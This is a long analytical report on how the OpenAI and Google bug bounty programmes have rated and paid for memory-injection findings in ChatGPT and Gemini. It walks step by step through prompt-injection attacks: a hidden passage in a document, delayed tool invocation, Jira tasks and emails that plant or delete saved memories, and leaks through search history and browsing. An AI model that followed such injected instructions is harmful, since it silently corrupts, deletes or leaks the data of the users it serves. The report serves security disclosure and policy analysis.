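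Embrace The Red also suggests stopping ChatGPT from opening the same address twice in a session. That would hamper an attacker who had only 36 pages, but not one who had built the full set.

None of this prevents a memory write. The attack that alters medical history would still work with every outside link blocked. Radware lists a single fix for a report that covered several attacks. OpenAI probably changed the exfiltration channel that ZombieAgent used, but it is unknown whether it also changed the memory write.

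OpenAI's March 2026 post helps explain the preference for fixing leaks. OpenAI assumes that some injected instructions will get past the model and tries to limit the damage they can do. It says an attack needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong hands). Its main example of a sink is sending information to a third party. The safeguards it describes check for this and either block the transmission or show the user what would be sent.

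This is a reasonable way to deal with leaks. But writing to memory is also dangerous when an attacker can do it, and OpenAI's own principle is that dangerous actions should not happen silently. Asking users to approve memories that come from files would follow from that principle, but the post doesn't propose it.

### Memory and connected apps after ZombieAgent

OpenAI had already limited memory alongside connected apps before Radware reported ZombieAgent. Users described a related restriction in *ChatGPT can't create new memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. They found that ChatGPT had stopped saving notes and that turning off the connectors' "Developer Mode" brought the feature back.

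Information can now pass between ChatGPT's memory and connected apps in both directions. OpenAI's help page on memory lists content from apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, and its *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may share relevant existing memories with a connected app when memory is on. The strict separation Radware described in 2025 no longer seems to hold in that form, although OpenAI may have added other protections.

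The change matters for memory injection because anyone can email a user. In Radware's 2025 attack, the user had to give ChatGPT a malicious file before anything reached memory. If memory can now include content from the user's inbox, an email the user never opened might be enough to plant a memory, unless OpenAI filters it.

Removing a remembered fact completely has also become more work. OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory, the chat where the fact first came up, and any copy in the memory summary, other chats, files or connected apps. Disconnecting an app stops future access but doesn't remove past conversations that already used its content.

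## What OpenAI's bounty rules pay for, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's security bounty excluded faults in model behaviour from the day it opened in April 2023. The Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, pays for some of them, including prompt injection attacks that leak a user's data. A memory write that leaks nothing might also qualify as a "harmful action", but OpenAI didn't define the term in its announcement of the programme.

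### The 2023 exclusion

OpenAI (2023) announced its security bounty on 11 April 2023, with rewards from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones. The programme excluded model safety issues from the start. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, written that week, quotes the programme page's explanation that these issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI also said that solving them could take substantial research.

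When OpenAI closed Rehberger's May 2024 report as a "Model Safety Issue", it was apparently applying a rule written a year before ChatGPT had memory. The programme page's examples of such issues in July 2024 were jailbreaks, offensive replies, malicious code and invented answers. In all of these, the person typing gets the bad output, whereas in memory injection a stranger's text changes someone else's data.

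As an exception to the rule, OpenAI would reward a problem with the content of prompts and responses if it had "an additional directly verifiable security impact" on a service the bounty covered. A false memory arguably meets that test, since a triager can see it in the user's memory settings. OpenAI must have read the exception more narrowly, or decided that a false memory had no security impact.

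Piao and colleagues class OpenAI's arrangement as one of eight "back channels" they found, in which a vendor accepts AI reports outside its bounty and pays nothing for them. In what they call a provocative simplification, software engineers get the ordinary bug reports and data scientists get the AI ones. If that was true at OpenAI, memory reports were going to the wrong people. Someone who retrains models can make ChatGPT less likely to follow injected instructions, but a product engineer has to add a confirmation step before ChatGPT saves a note.

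OpenAI raised its security bounty's maximum to $100,000 in March 2025. *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), which announced the increase, also listed prompt injection among the subjects of OpenAI's cybersecurity grants and described defending agents against it as part of the company's security work. OpenAI was therefore funding prompt injection research as security while still directing reports of model issues outside its security bounty.

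### The Safety Bug Bounty, clause by clause

On 25 March 2026, OpenAI launched a programme for reports of serious safety and abuse problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. This removes the obstacle Rehberger met in 2024, because researchers no longer have to convince OpenAI that a problem is a security vulnerability to have a chance of payment.

The clause on third-party prompt injection is the most relevant to memory injection. It covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent and tricks it into "performing a harmful action or leaking the user's sensitive information". The attack must work at least 50% of the time.

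An ordinary ChatGPT conversation may not count as an agent. OpenAI's examples are its browser, ChatGPT Agent and "similar agentic products". However, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the rules also cover connectors and other ChatGPT tools that act for the user or access the user's data. The memory tool fits that description reasonably well.

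A more general clause covers any other potentially harmful action by an agentic product, provided the report shows "plausible and material harm". For flaws outside the listed categories, OpenAI decides case by case, and looks for a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The 2023 rules also used the word "discrete". OpenAI will now consider flaws in the model's behaviour, but it still prefers flaws it can fix.

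Memory injection meets that test better than the 2024 label implied. Rehberger's 2024 proposals for limiting the memory tool are discrete steps, and by late 2025 OpenAI had built something like one of them for connectors.

Jailbreaks remain out of scope, although OpenAI runs private programmes for certain kinds. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward in its biology programme to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that defeats a whole preset biosafety challenge. This reward is for a fault in model behaviour rather than a discrete bug, so OpenAI will evidently pay for such faults when it considers the possible harm serious enough. The difficulty of fixing them therefore can't be the whole reason for leaving them out of a bounty.

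If a flaw gives someone access to data or functions beyond their permissions, OpenAI wants it sent to the security programme from the start. Transfers between the two programmes should help researchers who choose the wrong form, but only if the report reaches OpenAI.

OpenAI may not see every report submitted to its bounty programmes. Both programmes run on Bugcrowd, and PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes a security report that Bugcrowd closed before OpenAI had seen it. PromptArmor, a security company, had found that OpenAI's log viewer for developers loaded images from addresses containing private data, much as the Mac app had in 2024. It submitted the report in November 2025 and answered four rounds of follow-up, but Bugcrowd closed the report as "Not applicable" on 4 December. OpenAI learned of the flaw from PromptArmor's public article, confirmed it, and reopened the report on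 22 January 2026. Bugcrowd gave Schwartzman's 2024 report nearly the same label, so OpenAI may never have seen that one either.

### The 50% threshold

A reproducibility rule helps triagers tell a real flaw from a fluke, because a model can respond differently to the same text each time. It also gives engineers the reliable test they need to know whether a repair worked.

One of Rehberger's 2024 attacks through web pages, described as "flaky" on Embrace The Red, would probably have missed the threshold. His later versions worked close to 100% of the time and would have passed easily. The email that OpenAI used in March 2026 as its example of a modern injection attack worked half the time in testing, just enough to meet the threshold.

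Memory attacks have more difficulty meeting the threshold because they happen in two stages. ChatGPT has to save the note and then use it in a later conversation. If it saves the note in 70% of attempts and uses a saved note 70% of the time, the whole attack works 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), just under the threshold. The same report would pass if OpenAI counted only the memory write. OpenAI did not specify in its announcement which it would count, or how many attempts a researcher should make.

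A few attempts can give a misleading picture of how often an attack works. If an attack works 60% of the time and a triager tries it five times, there is about a one in three chance that it will succeed at most twice. A log of twenty or thirty runs would help a researcher whose attack has a success rate close to the threshold.

The threshold is also a poor measure of danger. An attacker who plants text on a popular website, or emails it to thousands of people, can do harm even if it works much less than half the time. If 10,000 people's assistants read the text and it worked 5% of the time, it would alter 500 memories, each of which could affect conversations for months.

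One report to the security programme shows that a serious problem can be hard to reproduce, though the case involved neither memory nor an attacker. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) says he reported that ChatGPT had displayed what looked like another person's medical data. Reviewers first closed the report as not reproducible. OpenAI later validated an underlying flaw that occurred "only in narrow conditions", and the report received the top priority rating and a $2,000 reward. This is the researcher's own account, and OpenAI has not confirmed that the data belonged to another user.

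### How much each programme pays

The safety programme's top reward at launch was $7,500. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI offered it for high-severity, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommended fixes, and kept discretion over every payment. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, gives the same figure and contrasts it with the security programme's $100,000.

The gap has probably grown since. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI increased its security rewards in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. Pogorelec mentions no increase for safety reports.

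Average payments were much closer together, at least at first. According to Quinn, the safety programme rewarded two reports in its first few days, at an average of $500, though two payments are too few to establish a typical amount. The security programme's average over the previous three months was about $591. It had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

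The choice of programme may therefore make little difference to the payout for a modest finding, but it could change the payout for a severe one by tens of thousands of dollars. OpenAI can also move the report to the other programme after the researcher has chosen.

### Three hypothetical reports

Suppose a researcher has three attacks that each start when a user asks ChatGPT to summarise a shared document, and that each work eight times out of ten. Suppose also that OpenAI accepts ChatGPT with memory as an agentic product.

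If a document makes ChatGPT falsely record that the user is a vegetarian, no data leaks, so the report qualifies under the prompt injection clause only if saving the note is a "harmful action". OpenAI could reasonably say that it isn't, since the likely result is some poor restaurant suggestions. The general clause on agents doesn't help much, because it requires material harm.

The researcher could strengthen the report by using the same technique to plant a different note. A false entry saying that the user tolerates penicillin, for example, could plausibly lead to injury. A rule based on harm has the odd result that the reward may depend on how alarming the planted note is, even though the flaw in every case is that a stranger can write to the user's memory.

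The security programme might be the better place for the report, despite the 2024 closure. In its policy on public identifiers, OpenAI describes security vulnerabilities as flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, distributed software and data. A false note that a stranger adds to memory compromises the integrity of data. But the policy excludes model safety problems involving "behavior or content", and OpenAI could classify the report as one of these.

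**Deletion of all memories.** Here the document makes ChatGPT erase all its stored memories of the user. Whether this qualifies still depends on the meaning of "harmful action", but the researcher has a much stronger case because the loss is immediate, easy to prove with a list of memories before and after, and doesn't depend on ChatGPT using a false note later. There is also a clearly discrete fix, since ChatGPT could ask the user to confirm the deletion, as Rehberger proposed in 2024.

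OpenAI might answer that the user can supply the facts again. The newer version of memory, which draws on past chats, might also restore some of them automatically. That would be a fair reason to lower the severity but a weak one to reject the report, especially if the lost notes included a nut allergy that the user assumed was still saved.

The document plants an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that makes it send the user's later conversations to an outside server. This clearly qualifies because the clause covers leaks of sensitive information and the researcher can show the stolen text. It should also meet the old security exception for a directly verifiable impact. The researcher would sensibly try the security programme first because its maximum reward is higher.

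The memory write has little bearing on that decision, because a leak confined to one conversation would also qualify. OpenAI could resolve the report by closing the exfiltration channel, as it did with the Mac app. A researcher who then reported only the memory write would again have to argue that it causes harm.

These rules give researchers a reason to delay reporting. Someone who finds a way to write to memory can report it now and perhaps earn nothing, or keep it private while looking for a leak to combine it with, which leaves users exposed.

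Piao and colleagues quote another vendor's policy, which accepts a type of AI flaw only when an attacker uses the model's output to "change the state of a victim's account or data". On a natural reading, the false biography and the deletion would both meet that condition, and the reporter would not need to show what happened to the user afterwards.

### Outcomes so far

No researcher appears to have published the outcome of a memory injection report under the Safety Bug Bounty, so it is unknown how OpenAI interprets "harmful action" in these cases.

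The lack of public reports of payment is weak evidence that nobody has been paid. According to SecurityWeek, the safety programme follows the security programme's rules with some additions. Those rules have long restricted what researchers can publish. When the security bounty opened, Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told TechTarget that its nondisclosure requirement was "shortsighted". She worried that flaws OpenAI chose not to fix could still put people at risk without their knowing.

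## Google in 2025: a Gemini memory report rated low probability and low impact

In December 2024 Johann Rehberger reported to Google that a document could plant false memories in Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Google classified the finding as an abuse risk and rated both its probability and its impact low. Under Google's reward rules, only that combination earned no money. Rehberger published the attack in February 2025. Google explained its rating publicly, so readers can check its reasons against its own rules and later evidence. OpenAI had given no public explanation when it closed Rehberger's May 2024 report.

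### A restriction that lasted one turn

Gemini had a defence against this kind of attack before it had memory. Rehberger found it in November 2023 while testing the assistant, then called Bard. He reports in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* that hidden instructions could make it call its flight, hotel and YouTube tools, but not the tool that opened the user's email and documents. Google had apparently decided that the assistant shouldn't access private data in a turn (one user message and the reply to it) in which it also read text a stranger might have written.

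The restriction ended with the turn, but the stranger's text stayed in the conversation. Rehberger therefore wrote an email with hidden instructions to open a file when the user made the next request. He had Gemini read the email. When he then sent another message, Gemini fetched a document about cats from his drive and printed it. By then Gemini was answering its user, so it acted as though the user had asked for the file. Rehberger calls this technique delayed tool invocation.

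Rehberger reported it to Google that November, and Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue. The danger was limited at the time because Google had already stopped Gemini from leaking data through image addresses. He warned that the impact would be high if someone found another leak, or if Google gave Gemini tools that could write as well as read. According to Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini's long-term memory*, Google took no further steps against delayed tool invocation once there was no known way to get the data out. OpenAI similarly fixed the leak in its Mac app but not the injection.

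### The December 2024 report

Memory gave Gemini something to write to. Google offered the feature only to subscribers of Gemini Advanced, the paid version, so Rehberger bought a month's subscription to test it. He found that the old restriction seemed to cover the memory tool too, and that the old trick got past it. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes the attack:

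1. The user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. The document contains a passage of hidden instructions.
2. Gemini writes an ordinary summary and adds a condition near the end: if the user replies with one of a few common words, it should save certain facts about them.
3. The summary closes by offering to tell the user more.
4. The user answers yes or no. Either word meets the condition, and Gemini saves the false notes.

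Rehberger then asked Gemini about his age, to check that it would use what it had saved. It had him down as 102.

A careful user could have caught this, because the summary stated the condition in plain words and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved the notes, with a link to the page that lists them. Rehberger described the attack as a bit like phishing, since the attacker has to get the user to continue the conversation, though he thought that was "probably not that difficult".

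He recommended that Gemini ask the user before saving any memory. He also wanted it to ask before using any sensitive tool once the conversation contained untrusted content, which would extend Google's restriction from a single turn to the rest of the chat.

Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory* reproduces the explanation Google gave the news site Ars Technica. Google considered the probability low because an attacker had to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and then into triggering the planted instructions. It considered the impact low because Gemini's memory had "limited impact on a user session". Google rated the report "Low/Low" because it considered the method "not a scalable, specific vector of abuse".

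### Why Google called it an abuse risk

According to Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in force in early 2025, an abuse risk is often inherent to a feature that Google wants to keep. Google therefore aims to add protections against people exploiting the risk at scale, rather than simply eliminating it as it would a security vulnerability.

One of Google's examples is an app that lets users import their contacts to see which friends have joined. If the app doesn't limit lookups, a spammer can use it to build a database of people. Another is flooding a business on Google Maps with fake reviews. In both cases the harm comes from volume, and Google can reduce it with a quota or better detection.

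Gemini's memory doesn't fit these examples well. The spammer looks up contacts from their own account, whereas Rehberger's document triggered a feature in someone else's account, and a single write was enough to affect that person. Rehberger also bypassed a restriction meant to prevent such writes, which sounds a lot like a loophole.

How closely the bypass resembles a discrete flaw depends on how Google built the restriction, and accounts differ. Rehberger describes a limit on which tools Gemini will call in a given turn. Ars Technica reported that developers trained Gemini to resist such instructions, which is a much weaker barrier than a rule in code. If Google relied on training, it had a better case for not treating the bypass as a discrete flaw.

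Classifying the report as abuse also meant applying a test of scale. In its article on abuse risks, Google counts an attack as significant only if someone can scale it up or if it has privacy consequences, and puts one-off abuse out of scope. Google's remark about scalability follows that test closely. In its main security programme, Google instead welcomes technical vulnerabilities that "substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of user data". A false note does alter user data, so the dispute under that programme would probably have been about whether the effect was substantial.

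Google's abuse rules already covered something very close to memory injection. Its October 2023 criteria for AI reports included any prompt injection that the victim can't see and that alters the victim's account or assets (Google, 2023). Saved memories are surely part of an account's state. It is less clear whether Rehberger's injection was invisible, because he could hide the passage in the document but Gemini then displayed the condition and the notice.

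Google didn't say publicly that the report failed this clause. Meeting the clause makes a report eligible for a reward but doesn't guarantee one, and Google sets the amount by probability and impact. Google rated the report, although it could have rejected it as a known issue, since the same rules exclude those and Google had known about delayed tool invocation for a year.

### The report on Google's reward grid

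| Probability | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Hall of fame credit, no money |

The top reward dates from September 2020, when *Announcing new reward amounts for abuse risk researchers* (Henson and Hupa, 2020) raised it from $5,000. Henson and Hupa wrote that rewards were for reports that would lead to changes in a product's code rather than the removal of individual pieces of abusive content. Both of Rehberger's recommendations were code changes. From October 2025, Google used a separate reward table for AI reports.

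For probability, Google considers what the attacker needs beforehand and how likely the victim is to discover the attack. Rehberger needed a user to give Gemini his document, overlook the condition in the summary, reply, and ignore the notice. A user who read the notice would learn about the attack and could delete the notes straight away, and both count against a higher rating. Google's low rating was defensible on those facts, though medium would have been too.

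The rules also let the reward panel pay less for a flaw that requires "unusual user interaction". Asking an assistant for a summary and answering a question are ordinary interactions. But Google has long been wary of reports that depend on deceiving people. An older list on Google's *bag of tricks* page includes attacks that facilitate phishing or social engineering among the findings that don't qualify. A high rating was unlikely once Google had described Rehberger's attack as phishing.

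Google rates impact by privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, and by how many users are at risk. A note that someone is 102 and believes the Earth is flat exposes no private data and causes no financial loss. Only paying subscribers had the feature, which would also have lowered the rating, although Google didn't mention it. The low rating is weak because Rehberger chose silly notes for a demonstration, and an attacker could use the same method to record falsely that the user has no drug allergies.

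If Google had accepted that example and raised the impact to medium, the reward would have been $100 to $500. The reward would have been the same if Google had raised only the probability to medium, perhaps because Gemini showed no notice. Rehberger would have received $1,337 if Google had raised both ratings to medium or only one of them to high. He would have needed high ratings for both to earn anything near the maximum.

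The disagreement was therefore over a few hundred dollars, unless Rehberger could have persuaded Google to raise its rating by more than one step. Whether Google would fix the problem mattered more. Google's own definition says a vulnerability needs a fix, but because the report was classified as abuse, a fix was optional. According to the ticket, the product team might still choose to make one. Rehberger promised to update his post if he heard of a change, and the post mentions none.

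### Did the attack depend on a tricked user?

Google was right that the victim had to take part, but "tricked" makes the victim's part sound more unusual than it was. People ask assistants to summarize documents from other people, and the attacker needs no further deception to get them to do that. The need for a reply was hardly an obstacle either, since both accepting and declining the offer would trigger the attack. A user who closed the chat without answering would have been safe.

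The main protection was a notice that let the user see what was happening. Rehberger acknowledged that the notice was good but thought many people might ignore it. He also expected planted conditions to become harder to spot as models' replies grew longer.

Later in February 2025, a research team reported to Google a set of Gemini attacks that required even less from the victim. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, the attacker needs only the victim's email address and puts the instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. Depending on the victim's settings, the invitation can appear in the calendar without being accepted. When the victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings and then says thanks, Gemini carries out the delayed instruction. The team used this to open windows and turn on a boiler in a connected home.

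The study did not use it to write to memory, relying instead on Rehberger's demonstration. It rated disinformation planted in memory as very likely but low risk overall, so it disagrees with Google about probability and mostly agrees about impact. The agreement on impact is uncertain because the study's text calls the safety impact minor, while its summary table lists it as negligible. On the study's own scale, a very likely attack with minor impact is a medium risk.

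Gavish, a member of Google's AI security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that an indirect prompt injection attack may be possible "without any input directly from the user". Gavish was describing Gemini in 2026, when it was connected to many sources of data, whereas Rehberger's attack began with a file that the user had uploaded. The 2024 rating could therefore have been fair at the time and become outdated as Google connected Gemini to more of its users' data.

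### "Limited impact on a user session"

A saved note carries over into later sessions, so a session is an odd unit for measuring harm from memory. Rehberger compared the problem to memory corruption in ordinary computers. He suggested that an assistant with false memories might withhold information, avoid certain subjects or give misinformation.

The harm may also be hard to notice. A Slashdot commenter gave the example of medical advice from an assistant whose memory wrongly lists the user's age as 102. The advice could be correct for a 102-year-old, so a user who checked it against another source might confirm it without realising that it was meant for someone of a different age.

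Pulipaka and colleagues later tested how often a false note about the user affects a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in their own reconstruction of an assistant with memory. With the note in context, it influenced 83% of conversations on a related subject and 5% of those on an unrelated one. When the model acted as an agent, the note influenced 89% of related tasks and 17% of unrelated ones.

Google's premise would hold for most sessions on those numbers, and fail for the sessions in which the note is relevant.

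The percentages may not apply to the product that Google rated. The model is different, and *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agents' memory, found that their success varied substantially between memory systems.

### Could anyone do it at scale?

Nothing in Rehberger's document was specific to its victim, so an attacker could have sent the same file to thousands of people, with each additional target requiring only another email. Google may have rated the impact low because few of those people would go through all the steps, but that is a reason to rate the probability low. The same weakness would then have lowered both ratings.

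Pulipaka and colleagues built a reusable attack template that could carry many different false notes in many kinds of document. Gemini 3.1 Pro saved the intended note in 88.6% of tests when the note concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or similar matters. The rate fell to zero when they added instructions to the system prompt telling the model not to form memories from outside content, and it stayed at zero when they adapted the attack to that defence. The defence is easy to apply and worked in the laboratory, but the attack it stopped tries to get the note saved while the model is processing the document. Delayed tool invocation waits for the user's next message, so these results don't show that the same instructions would stop it.

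The best evidence that people want to plant memories on a large scale comes from Microsoft. In February 2026 it reported finding 50 distinct prompts in 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic. The prompts came from 31 companies and tried to make assistants remember a business favourably, typically as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning. The companies were real businesses in fields including finance, health and law, and one was a security vendor. They needed little skill, because free tools generate the links, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

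A year after Google's statement, ordinary businesses were attempting memory injection as marketing, which makes it hard to argue that the technique in general doesn't scale.

It provides much less evidence about Rehberger's attack, because the companies used a different method. When the user clicks a "Summarize with AI" button, the link opens an assistant with the prompt already filled in, much like the links Tenable reported to OpenAI in April 2025. The assistant receives the prompt as if the user had typed it, so a restriction on untrusted documents wouldn't apply. The companies also don't have to hide a passage in a document or wait for the user to reply.

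Microsoft also counted attempts, and did not report how many memories the prompts had planted. It noted that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its examples of such links are for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, but not Gemini. However, the searches it recommends to security teams do include Gemini addresses.

Google's own threat researchers, however, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known prompt injection attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that they mostly found website owners running experiments or playing pranks, without the more advanced methods in recent research. The malicious category still grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google left social media for a separate study, and a public web archive wouldn't include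 a document that an attacker had emailed to a Gemini user.

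## Google in 2025 and 2026: memory reports that earned a reward

Google paid for at least four later reports about Gemini's memory. Two came from Tenable in April 2025 and showed that an attacker could extract the user's saved notes from Gemini. The other two came from a researcher who publishes as Behi and used a stranger's text to alter or delete the notes. Google classified both of Tenable's findings as abuse risks, as it had Rehberger's unpaid report, so that classification can't be the reason he earned nothing. Behi reports receiving $15,000 for the deletion, more than the highest reward on the grid Google applied to Rehberger.

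### Two leaks in April 2025

Gemini's memory appears to users as "saved information", and Tenable found two ways to extract it.

One attack exploited a Gemini feature that read the user's past Google searches to personalise its answers. The feature couldn't distinguish the user's own searches from anyone else's. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model*, advisory TRA-2025-23, describes a hostile web page that makes a visitor's browser run searches chosen by the attacker, which then appear in the visitor's history. In a later conversation, Gemini reads those searches and follows them as instructions. In Tenable's demonstration, Gemini answered a greeting with a link whose address contained the saved information, so clicking it would send that information to the attacker.

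Search history worked much like memory here, although it is a log of searches rather than a set of notes that the assistant keeps. A stranger added text to it, the text stayed there after the user left the page, and Gemini used it later.

The other attack used Gemini's browsing tool. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, advisory TRA-2025-21, reports that injected instructions could make Gemini open a web address containing the saved information. Google had already restricted leaks through images and ordinary links, but those restrictions didn't cover browsing. OpenAI had left a similar gap when it released a Mac app without url_safe.

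| | Search history (TRA-2025-23) | Browsing tool (TRA-2025-21) |
|---|---|---|
| Tenable reports the flaw | 4 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| Google classifies it as an abuse risk | 5 April | 17 April |
| Google assigns a severity | None on record | S2, on 5 June |
| Google awards a bounty | 10 April | 12 June |
| Google reports on the repair | 25 July | 18 June |
| Tenable's own rating | Medium | High |

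(Google's severity grades start at S0, the most serious.)

Google classified each report within a day. Tenable's memory report to OpenAI a few months earlier has no recorded classification. Google paid for the search history finding six days after receiving it and more than three months before giving Tenable the details of a fix, so it evidently decides on rewards without waiting for a repair.

Tenable doesn't give either amount. If Google used the same grid as for Rehberger's report, it must have rated each finding above low for probability, impact or both.

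Google now prevents Gemini from sending data out through the browsing tool during an indirect prompt injection, and Tenable confirmed on 19 June that its browsing attack no longer worked. For the search history attack, Google rolled back the vulnerable model and continued to harden the related personalisation features. Those changes probably affected both how Gemini treated the history and what it could leak. Tenable doesn't mention Google removing any searches that a hostile page might already have planted.

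Tenable twice delayed its search history advisory at Google's request, and showed Google a draft before publishing. That September, Tenable described both attacks and a third Gemini flaw in *The Trifecta* (2025). Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes the company's policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Researchers who want a reward must give Google time to fix a flaw before they publish, but Google says it doesn't try to control what they disclose.

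### One panel for security and abuse

When Tenable sent these reports, Google still handled AI abuse under its general abuse programme. Two of its security engineering managers, Jason Parsons and Zak Bennett, later admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. On 6 October 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists clearer scope and reward amounts as benefits of the change.

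The programme accepts reports of any flaw in which interaction with a generative AI system is integral. A single panel reviews every report and pays the highest reward available across the security and abuse categories, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* explains. Choosing the wrong category therefore doesn't reduce a researcher's reward, though it might under OpenAI's two programmes.

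Google didn't abolish the distinction between security and abuse. It numbered the eight categories S1 and S2 and A1 to A6, and the two S categories carry the highest rewards. Three of the eight matter for memory reports:

| Category | What it covers | Reported maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes to a victim's account or data with a clear security impact | $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones |
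| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 in both |
| Context manipulation | Persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment without significant user interaction | $5,000 |

Flagship products include Google Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Calendar. Standard products include AI Studio and the coding agent Jules. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise the top reward from $20,000 to $30,000.

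The description of context manipulation and the $5,000 cap are both second-hand. The description comes from Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*, a repost of ZDNET's coverage. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists the cap specifically for context manipulation, and McDade (2025), in *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, reports the same figure for comparable categories such as phishing enablement and model theft.

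Google's example of context manipulation is a calendar invitation that stores false information in the victim's assistant. This is memory injection, though Google doesn't call it that, so by October 2025 Google had a reward category that closely fitted the attack.

A different calendar attack falls under rogue actions. heise's *Google*, a news report on the launch, describes an attacker who uses a manipulated calendar entry to open someone's smart shutters and switch the lights on or off. At the maximum rates, reporting the shutter attack would earn four times as much as reporting a false memory planted through a calendar entry.

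The boundary between those categories is blurry because a saved memory is part of the data in a victim's account. The phrase "clear security impact" separates them. A false note that the user is vegetarian would probably count only as context manipulation. A researcher who deleted a user's whole memory could make a better case for a rogue action, and has good reason to do so because the panel pays the higher amount when both categories apply.

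If Google accepts a memory write as a rogue action, it could pay more for that report than for one about a leak, whereas OpenAI has favoured reports of leaks.

Rehberger's 2024 attack might not have qualified as context manipulation even if the category had existed. His false notes were persistent, but Google had objected that the user had to be drawn into the attack, and it could have made the same objection under the category's condition "without significant user interaction".

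### Prompt injection is not excluded

Google's programme does not exclude all prompt injection, though some press coverage of the launch suggested that it did. SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues were out of scope, and Infosecurity Magazine reported much the same. If that were true, Google could hardly pay for memory injection, and its own calendar example would be ineligible.

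The exclusion applies to direct prompt injection, in which users type instructions into their own session to get a response that the vendor doesn't want. This doesn't affect anyone else's account. Google treats the result as a content problem and asks people to report it through the product's feedback function, which is outside the bounty.

Indirect prompt injection can still qualify if it harms someone else. heise's list of bugs that Google accepts includes prompt injections that are invisible to the victim and change the state of the victim's account. Google's earlier abuse rules made nearly the same distinction, rejecting jailbreaks that produced bad output "in your own session".

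SecurityWeek's own list of eligible attacks supports the same reading. It includes changes to a victim's data and persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment, and injected instructions are the obvious way to do either. A researcher who read only the sentence on exclusions might have reported a memory injection through the feedback button and missed a reward of several thousand dollars.

### Behi's email and Jira reports

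In *Google paid me $15,000 for this Prompt Injection bug*, Behi describes two reports to Google about memory injection. Behi had found flaws in Google services before but had no experience with prompt injection. After a few hours of testing, Behi found that a malicious email could "pollute Gemini's memory". Google paid $1,337 for this report a few days after receiving it.

Behi says little else about the email attack, so it is unclear what Gemini saved, what the user had to ask for, and whether Gemini displayed a notice.

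The second report concerned Gemini Enterprise, a version of Gemini for businesses that connects to services such as Gmail, Dropbox and Jira. Companies use Jira to assign and track tasks. Behi set up a Jira workspace with one account for the attacker and another for the victim. To test whether Gemini would follow instructions in a task, Behi created a task that told it to print a harmless sentence. When Behi used the victim's account to ask for a summary of its tasks, Gemini printed the sentence instead of summarizing them.

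That showed an injection but no harm. Behi then looked for something the injected text could change. Gemini Enterprise can send emails and edit a calendar, but it typically requires the user's approval. Memory was the only data Behi found that it would modify without approval.

The attack that Behi reported went like this:

1. The attacker and the victim have access to the same Jira project. The attacker creates a task with instructions in its description and assigns it to the victim.
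2. The victim asks Gemini to summarise their Jira tasks.
3. Gemini follows the instructions, deletes every saved memory, and gives a one-word reply in place of the summary.

Behi checked the victim's saved memories afterwards and found none left. Google's email about the reward arrived a few weeks after the report.

Rehberger recommended in December 2024 that Gemini ask users before saving a memory. By June 2025, Google listed a "user confirmation framework" among its defences against prompt injection in Gemini. The framework made the assistant ask permission for email and calendar actions, but it didn't apply to memory when Behi tested Gemini Enterprise.

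Both amounts come from Behi's own account. Behi doesn't date either report or name the reward category, but the email report clearly came first, since its reward encouraged Behi to look further.

### Nothing, $1,337 or $15,000

All three reports below involve an outsider's text changing Gemini's memory.

| | Rehberger's document | Behi's email | Behi's Jira task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Gemini Advanced | Gemini | Gemini Enterprise |
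| What the attacker needed | A way to get a document to the user | A way to email the user | A Jira project shared with the user |
| What the user did | Asked for a summary, then replied | Not described | Asked for a summary |
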